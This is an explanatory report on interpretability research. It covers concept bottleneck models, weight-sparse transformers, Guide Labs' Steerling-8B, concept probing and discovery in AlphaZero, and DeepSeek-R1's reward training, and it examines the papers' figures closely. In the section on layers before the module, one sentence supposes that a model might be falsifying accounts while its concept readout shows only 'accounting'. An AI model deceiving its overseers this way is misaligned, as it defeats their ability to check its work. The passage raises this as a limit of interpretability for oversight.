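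Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest model took much longer to train. They call this extra time an "interpretability tax". For a model with three rules, it may mean minutes of computing.

A foundation model can also become partly legible without losing accuracy. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of these models so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The modified models performed about as well as existing ones on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision, but the network that computes how similar borrowers are is still opaque.

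### When the concepts are not given

Every method tested on the Broward data began with human concepts, such as age, sex and number of prior offences, so CORELS only had to combine them. The result is evidence against the tradeoff claim for problems of this kind, but it can't show whether a system that formed its own concepts would arrive at ours.

A toy example shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of its 20 switches are up, and the switches are set at random. A rule list that uses only some of the switches can do no better than guessing. Anyone who knows what an odd number is can state the pattern in one short sentence, and if the table had a column for "odd or even", one rule would be enough. Without that column, the Rashomon set contains no short rule list. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it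 is easy to construct tables with very small Rashomon sets, although most real tables seem to have large ones.

Images and text are difficult in the same way. A rule about the brightness of three pixels is easy to read but useless for recognising a chair. Simple models also gain little from noise here because, as Rudin notes, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Neural networks have their largest advantage on such problems because they form useful concepts from raw data.

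Rudin argues that these networks can still be interpretable in some sense without losing accuracy. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the bird's head or throat, with parts of its training pictures, and its prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. People can see which parts it matched, although the network learned for itself what counts as similar. Concept bottlenecks go further by making a network predict human-named concepts before it gives an answer.

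## Language models built to be interpretable

Koh and co-authors introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One part of such a model turns an input x into scores c for a list of human-named concepts, and another part works out the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

A network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for instance, might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" and add up the scores with fixed weights. A doctor could see how much each concept contributed to the grade, or correct the score for bone spurs and watch the grade change. Training takes more labels than usual, because someone has to mark the concepts in each X-ray as well as the correct grade.

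Nothing that the list leaves out can affect the answer. If the severity of a case also shows in a faint texture that nobody thought to name, the model has to ignore it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that bottleneck models often lose accuracy for this reason. Later designs therefore added a channel u for unnamed information:

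x → (c, u) → y

This recovers accuracy but weakens the guarantee, because training can push any useful information into u, including information about the named concepts. Designers discourage this by penalising overlap between u and c. Named scores can also encode information beyond the concepts they are named for, a fault called leakage. For example, a score for "sports" might also encode a person's gender. A reader would then know how much the score affected the answer but misunderstand why.

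A short list of concepts may be enough for X-rays, but the next word of a text can depend on almost anything people write about. Researchers at OpenAI responded by simplifying a network's connections until they could understand them, without using a list. The company Guide Labs instead made a list of more than 33,000 concepts.

### Cutting most of the connections

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can take input from every number in a token's vector, so the network can easily spread one concept over many neurons and, through superposition, use one neuron for many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept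 fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few inputs and outputs, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, called the task's circuit, that could do the task while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is the number of weights left in it. A model's interpretability score is its average circuit size over the 20 tasks, so a lower score is better.

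The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts next.

The researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict a mistake the model would make. To decide whether to print one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list dilutes this average, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models (ordinary ones, with all their weights) of similar capability. The circuit is therefore human-interpretable in the full sense, because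 people used it to correctly predict the system's behavior.

### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. They also plotted prediction loss against circuit size for many sparse models. The best models lie along a frontier, where neither measure can improve without the other getting worse.

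With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. This directly measures how much capability is lost by making a model more legible. But when the researchers widened the network and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. A wider network gives training more choice about which connections to keep, and leaves fewer connections per neuron. Larger models therefore achieved better combinations of capability and interpretability, although they still had to trade one against the other. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

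Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Sparse models have scattered weights, which make poor use of the faster circuits. Another reason is that training left many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

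The researchers limited the sparse model's connections but didn't impose any human concepts. Signals such as "type of quotation mark" emerged in training, so the extra computing doesn't show that human concepts are inefficient. Dense models may contain the same signals in a more tangled form. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal from a double mark to a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to print a single mark. If this holds generally, most of the extra computing is needed to untangle the concepts rather than to use them.

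Quotation marks and brackets are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because people designed them to follow simple rules. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly clear. Even on optimistic assumptions, the researchers expect the circuits for complex behaviour in stronger models to be extremely large, and they accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

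A circuit can also mislead because a weight that serves one function in a test may serve others elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

### A vocabulary for Steerling-8B

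Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that interpretability carries a small, fixed penalty and improves as models grow. This is a stronger claim for Steerling-8B than the OpenAI researchers make for sparse models. If it is right, Rudin's argument that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict extends from tabular data to general text.

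Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. When it writes, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. One reason for using diffusion is that the model learns to handle missing words, so researchers can hide a word in the input to measure its influence without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen.

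The team first built a list of concepts. An AI model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same one. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had an AI model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are subjects, such as academic and commercial publishing, and the others cover things like tone. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

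Since an AI model had named the concepts, the team checked the names with people. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, seeing only the words that were unusually common in passages about each one. In 55% of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17%, that the words were incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing their source. The AI model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. In this small sample, the AI model's names were about as good as people's, but a fair number of the concepts were unclear.

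### The concept module

Steerling has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the output layer, which scores the tokens. The module splits the final vector for each position, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the 33,732 concepts on the list. The unnamed part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown concepts", which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for any token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

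Suppose the score for "Austin" is 6, with 3 from the named concepts, 2 from the unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. A user can break down the 3 to see how much came from a particular concept, such as one for US cities. A user can also add a concept's vector to the model's activations to steer the text towards that subject.

The residual contains everything the other two parts miss, so the three always add up to the vector that went in. Because no information is lost, the module is not a bottleneck in the original sense, and any pressure to use the concepts has to come from training. One penalty applies when the module gets a passage's labels wrong. The labels mark whole passages, so the module combines its estimates for individual tokens. For example, three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give the passage a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Other penalties train the unnamed part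 to account for whatever the labelled concepts leave over and to overlap little with the named part. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

### What the scaling sweep measured

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the module. One type was a diffusion model like Steerling, and the other wrote from left to right, as most language models do. They trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets, then fitted curves to the lowest loss at each budget.

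They describe the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a factor of ten.

The curves have the form

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing budget and b is the rate of improvement. Adding the module raised b from 0.060 to 0.070 for the left-to-right models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the diffusion models. With ten times the compute, loss therefore falls by about 15% with the module in both cases, compared with 13% and 11% without it.

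Madsen and colleagues call this a small, fixed offset, but they give no single figure for the loss it adds, and the curves have different values of b, so they can't stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with the module would overtake the ordinary ones. A second set of fits, which estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, also favors the module. With it, the estimate falls from 1.86 to 1.19 for the left-to-right models and from 2.66 to 1.94 for the diffusion models.

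The researchers attribute the steeper curves to the list of concepts, which is the same length for every model and so burdens the smallest ones most. This is more plausible than legibility improving prediction so much. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling, so it puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size. The estimates of the remaining loss are also very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for the two types of model overlap. The sweep is decent evidence that the performance penalty for legibility doesn't grow over a tenfold range of compute, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty is.

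Fits to the small diffusion models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. That is a good forecast for a model trained with almost 250 times as much compute as the largest run in the sweep. But nobody trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data in the same way, so the forecast shows only that Steerling behaved like a larger version of the small models with the module.

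### Comparison with other models

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with six open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six other models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B.

Steerling beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B overall because of one benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without GSM8K, it falls slightly behind both. Its GSM8K score was 14.0% before a final stage of training with more mathematics and code, so its lead probably comes from the choice of training data. After instruction training, Steerling trailed other models by more, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model.

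Some of the shortfall is unrelated to interpretability. For much of the main training run, the software hid too many tokens, and Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The final stage of training more than reversed this drop. The models differ too much in data, compute and training for the comparison to isolate the concept module's effect on performance, but it does show that a model with such a module can match ordinary models from a few years earlier.

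### Does interpretability grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways and found that every measure improved as compute increased in the sweep. They then used the trends to forecast Steerling's results.

| Measure | What it tests | Forecast | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
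| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between the named and unnamed parts | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of output scores from the named and unnamed parts together | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | Whether the tokens a concept favours match its name, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These forecasts use compute alone, which explains 50% to 75% of the variation among the small models. Fits that use the number of parameters and the amount of data separately explain more, and they predict an independence loss of 0.62. Steerling's actual loss was 1.55, which is much worse.

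The concept loss is hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is only slightly lower, so on its own it is weak evidence that the module detects concepts well.

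Steering is better evidence that the named concepts affect what the model writes. An AI judge rated how strongly generated text expressed each of 72 random concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2. Text from the model after its main training run scored 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt named and described the concept, and 1.07 when the researchers injected the concept's vector. The injection also made the writing worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the injection was. Extra training in responding to injections helped, and the final score was 1.25.

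### The unnamed part of each prediction

Concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it is not the share of a prediction that people can understand. In the "Austin" example it would be 5/6, or 83%, although named concepts account for only half the score. Steerling's concept contribution of 0.876 therefore means that about 12% of the output passes through the residual and the other 88% comes from named and unnamed concepts, in proportions the measure doesn't show.

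Concept contribution can also rise when the unknown concepts become more powerful. Steerling stores these concepts in compressed form to save memory. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, concept contribution was about 0.90 without compression and 0.80 with it, although the named concepts were the same. A rise with scale could have the same cause, so it doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more legible.

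Another test on a model of that size comes closest to directly measuring how much capability is lost by making a model interpretable. The researchers removed the residual, so every prediction had to go through the named and unnamed concepts. Loss was clearly higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where random guessing gives 25%. The researchers kept the residual because removing it hurt performance so much. A strict bottleneck would also require removing the unnamed concepts, which would probably hurt performance further, but they did not try it.

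### The layers before the module

Steerling has 32 transformer layers, and the module describes only the last layer's output vector. On the Dallas question, the module might show that a concept for US cities raised the score for "Austin", but not whether the earlier layers had first identified the state as Texas. Finding that out would take the kind of tracing that Lindsey and colleagues did on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

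Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define interpretability as the ability to answer specified questions about an output and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also note that the module would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model. It would therefore add little overhead, but most of the computation added at that scale would take place in layers the module doesn't explain.

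The vocabulary also limits what an overseer can learn, because most of the concepts are subject areas. An overseer who knew that a model was drawing on "accounting" couldn't tell from that whether it was correcting the accounts or falsifying them.

### What the labels build in

Steerling's concepts match their names in large part because of how it is trained. For part of training, the software replaces the module's own estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels. When a passage is labelled as academic publishing, the output layer predicts the hidden words from a sum that includes that concept's vector. Training then tends to adjust the vector until it makes words such as "ISBN" more likely. No penalty directly ties a concept to particular words, as Madsen and colleagues note, but this arrangement makes the link hard to avoid.

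They tested how much the replacement matters, again on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Alignment reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the software kept using the correct labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it phased them out early. Capability was about the same in both cases. This counts against the tradeoff claim, since stronger pressure towards human concepts made them clearer without visibly reducing capability.

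The model learned concepts that people and an AI labelling system had supplied, so it doesn't support the convergence claim. Alignment in the sweep rose mainly with the amount of training text, as one would expect if the models were gradually learning which words go with each label. The trend therefore doesn't test Olah's curve, which describes the concepts that networks form when nobody chooses the concepts for them. The ordinary models in the sweep had no concept module, so these measures can't show whether those models became easier or harder to understand as they grew.

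### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Steerling's training run shows the risk of extrapolating from small models. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then slipped. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts stayed low until the final third, when it rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues blame hiding too many tokens and using correct labels less as training went on. They had seen no such problem when they tested these settings on small models. The final stage of training undid part of the damage.

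The list would also be less adequate for a much larger model. Its entries come from existing text, so they cover what people already write about. If the model found a useful pattern that nobody had described, the list would have no label for it, and the module would have to represent it with unknown concepts or leave it in the residual. Concept contribution could stay high even if a growing share of the model's best predictions came from ideas that no person could name.

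## AlphaZero: human and new concepts in a superhuman chess player

Unlike Steerling, AlphaZero learned without any human examples, so any human concepts inside it can't have come from imitation. This game-playing program from DeepMind taught itself chess, then beat top players and the previous generation of chess programs.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to simulate promising continuations and judge where they lead. In training, it runs 800 simulations before each move.

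The network starts with random parameters, so at first it can't distinguish good moves from bad ones. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses a slightly better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the outcome closer to the results of the games. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats, with no reward for playing or thinking like a person.

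### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple formula used to predict a concept from a network's activations. The researchers first had to express each concept as a number. For many concepts, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. These formulas score things like material (the pieces each side has left), king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 formulas themselves, for concepts such as whether a player still has both bishops.

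They then took up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers. For a concept with a range of values, the prediction is

w · z + b

where z is the list of 16,384 activations at that layer, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents in the data. The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 new positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, since some concepts are easy to read off without any learning.

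Many concepts were hard to predict from any layer until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, probe scores rose quickly over the early layers and typically levelled off by about the tenth. In a longer preprint of the paper, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report that the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 at that depth from step 64,000 onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without the search.

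The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result from human concepts. Material helped predict it after 2,000 training steps, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the value of each piece relative to a pawn settled near the values beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions of the network before he saw these results. He also thought AlphaZero had learned about material first and king safety later.

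This is better evidence for convergence than the tests with pictures and captions, and it is what the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules. Those rules make the queen powerful for every player, so chess may leave less room for different concepts than medicine or politics does.

Shared concepts also did not lead to the same moves. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts developed similarly when they retrained AlphaZero from a different random start. But at one well-known point in the opening, two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, while the other two gave a different reply nearly 90%. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good.

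### Concepts that the probes missed

Some concepts were hard to predict even at the end of training. Many involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, because there are many pawns and a probe with few weights can't cover them all.

Other concepts were easy to read in the early layers and much harder in the later ones. Stockfish's score for threats also became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, and then harder again. This looks like a small version of Olah's curve, in which concepts become more alien beyond human level. But the later layers might have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The threat score is also only Stockfish's formula for a human concept, and AlphaZero could beat Stockfish. AlphaZero may share the idea of a threat but be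 better at judging how serious one is.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50 to 65% in deeper layers. The researchers describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But they also note that the network's rating falls from 2750 to close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The deeper layers may therefore represent some habits suited to ordinary chess rather than a superior understanding of the game.

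### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose that kings in the database are usually safe once they have castled. A probe for king safety would then score well even on a network that represents only whether the king has castled. Testing the probe on new positions from the same database would not expose the mistake, because they contain the same correlation.

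Even if the network represents the concept, it may not use it to choose moves. Predicting the network's evaluation from human concepts doesn't show that the network uses them either, because two quantities can be correlated without one causing the other. The best test is to change the activations that encode the concept and see whether the network plays differently. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model when they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California.

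McGrath and colleagues explain that this is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board often changes several others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can alter the network's activations directly instead, but that may push it into a state that never occurs in play and make its output incoherent.

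Research on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, suggests that what a network represents can differ from what it uses to choose a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts a finding that Leela learned to look ahead within its network. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, the network's ingrained preferences among moves, override this look-ahead, so someone who found the right continuation in the activations could still predict the wrong move.

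### Searching for concepts people lack

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started from the search, which produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it has more of some quality, a direction in the activations may correspond to that quality. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v for which

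v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Of the lists that satisfy this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, so that it uses few activations. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at different moves, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

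The researchers used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the other. Choosing these positions favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

A direction found this way might describe only one position, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn from it. For each direction, they collected other positions that fit the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned much more from positions that shared a concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

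The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely play it because it is too risky without a computer's accuracy. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept in chess is usually related to familiar ones.

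One of their examples shows how close a new concept can be to human ones. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they usually give up a queen for an immediate gain, whereas AlphaZero did it for a long-term advantage.

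### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

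| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.)

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but its true size could easily be from 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four.

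The study also had no control group. The players may have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange-looking move, which would help with any puzzle taken from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. A comparison with a second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this explanation. The researchers ran this comparison with the student networks, but players at this level are harder to recruit. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

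The evidence from Go covers many more people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that human players improved after AlphaGo, as they broke away from traditional strategies. This is consistent with people learning from superhuman play, but the finding doesn't show which concepts they learned.

### Concepts nobody has described

The grandmasters may have learned to use some concepts that nobody can yet put into words. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. The player who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Being able to predict some of AlphaZero's moves this way suggests that the concept is partly human-interpretable even without a definition.

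Humans may be unable to learn other concepts. Been Kim, a co-author of both AlphaZero studies, said in a talk about the study that none of the experts learned some of them (Kim, 2023, *Alignment and Interpretability*). But the players received different sets of concepts, so a failure could mean only that one person, with a few examples and limited time, did not see the pattern. Kim added that coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching players of this level one new thing.

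Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's network the human and teachable concepts leave unexplained. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using a list of concepts, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Schut and colleagues' method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and some of the candidates they discarded may have been noise. AlphaZero therefore shows that a superhuman player can share many human concepts and still have others that people lack, but it doesn't show that any of those others are impossible for people to understand.

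It is also unclear how much AlphaZero's strength depends on the unfamiliar concepts. According to Kim, both versions of AlphaZero used to find these concepts were already superhuman, so it did not need whatever it learned last to surpass people. It might have learned other non-human concepts earlier, though. Its search also examines far more positions than a person can, which would be an advantage even if the network contained only human concepts.

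### New words for machine concepts

Kim compares the gap between people and machines to the gap between languages. The Korean word *jeong* means an affection, somewhere between liking and loving, that grows only with time. A foreigner has to learn something about Korean culture to understand it fully. Kim argues that people should similarly expand what they know to understand machines, instead of forcing everything a machine does into existing human concepts.

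Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts. A new label would let people refer to a concept briefly and combine it with others, as chess players do with "fork" and "pin". It would also remind them that a network's version of a concept such as "sentiment" may differ from theirs. Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that superhuman machines will widen the gap between human and machine concepts because these machines can do things people don't yet know how to do. But superhuman performance doesn't necessarily widen that gap, because a machine can outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster or more accurately.

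In a later experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, by training only the vector for each new word. To teach a word for "single-sentence", for example, they paired prompts asking for that kind of answer with one-sentence replies. Across seven concepts, the new words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in the model's answers.

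The model could also describe what the words meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions produced 83% of the intended change on average. One suggested synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", which makes little sense to a person. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a reason for caution when reading a model's text, because an ordinary word can affect models in ways readers wouldn't expect.

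Most of these new words stood for things people already understand, such as short answers and flattery. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a word can convey a concept as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's. Naming a concept is also easier than understanding it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a suitable test, in which a model teaches someone a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then has to say whether it applies in new positions.

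Language models are not yet good at putting such ideas into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight models to explain why Stockfish 18, the strongest chess program, rated one move above another. Each explanation had to be a short program that checks for a feature of a position. It should detect the feature in positions that follow the better move, but not in positions that follow the worse move or in similar positions where the player has since lost the advantage. The score was the lowest of its accuracies on these three kinds of position.

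Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. One of its explanations checked only whether each side's queen stood on a particular square. Press and Golubev then had the models propose general ideas, kept those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and chose the ideas that best fitted each move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the best result of any model but still below the average of about 35% for a program that answered at random. Fifteen titled players chose the new explanations over the old in 60% of comparisons, but the margin of error included 50%.

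## DeepSeek-R1: what happens to written reasoning under reward for correct answers

AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its own games, without copying human moves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had used much the same method to train a language model to reason. The paper describes two models. R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek then built R1 to fix problems in R1-Zero's writing. Unlike AlphaZero, both started from a model that had already learned from human text.

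### Reward for the answer alone

Developers often show a model examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It trained the model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, so the content of the reasoning was not scored.

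The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward, r, with the others:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The same A applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a pointless phrase in a correct attempt along with the step that solved the problem.

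R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. But the text was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through a problem. DeepSeek thinks the switching may come from the original model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

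### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and reasonably readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the original model on these examples, then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

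language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

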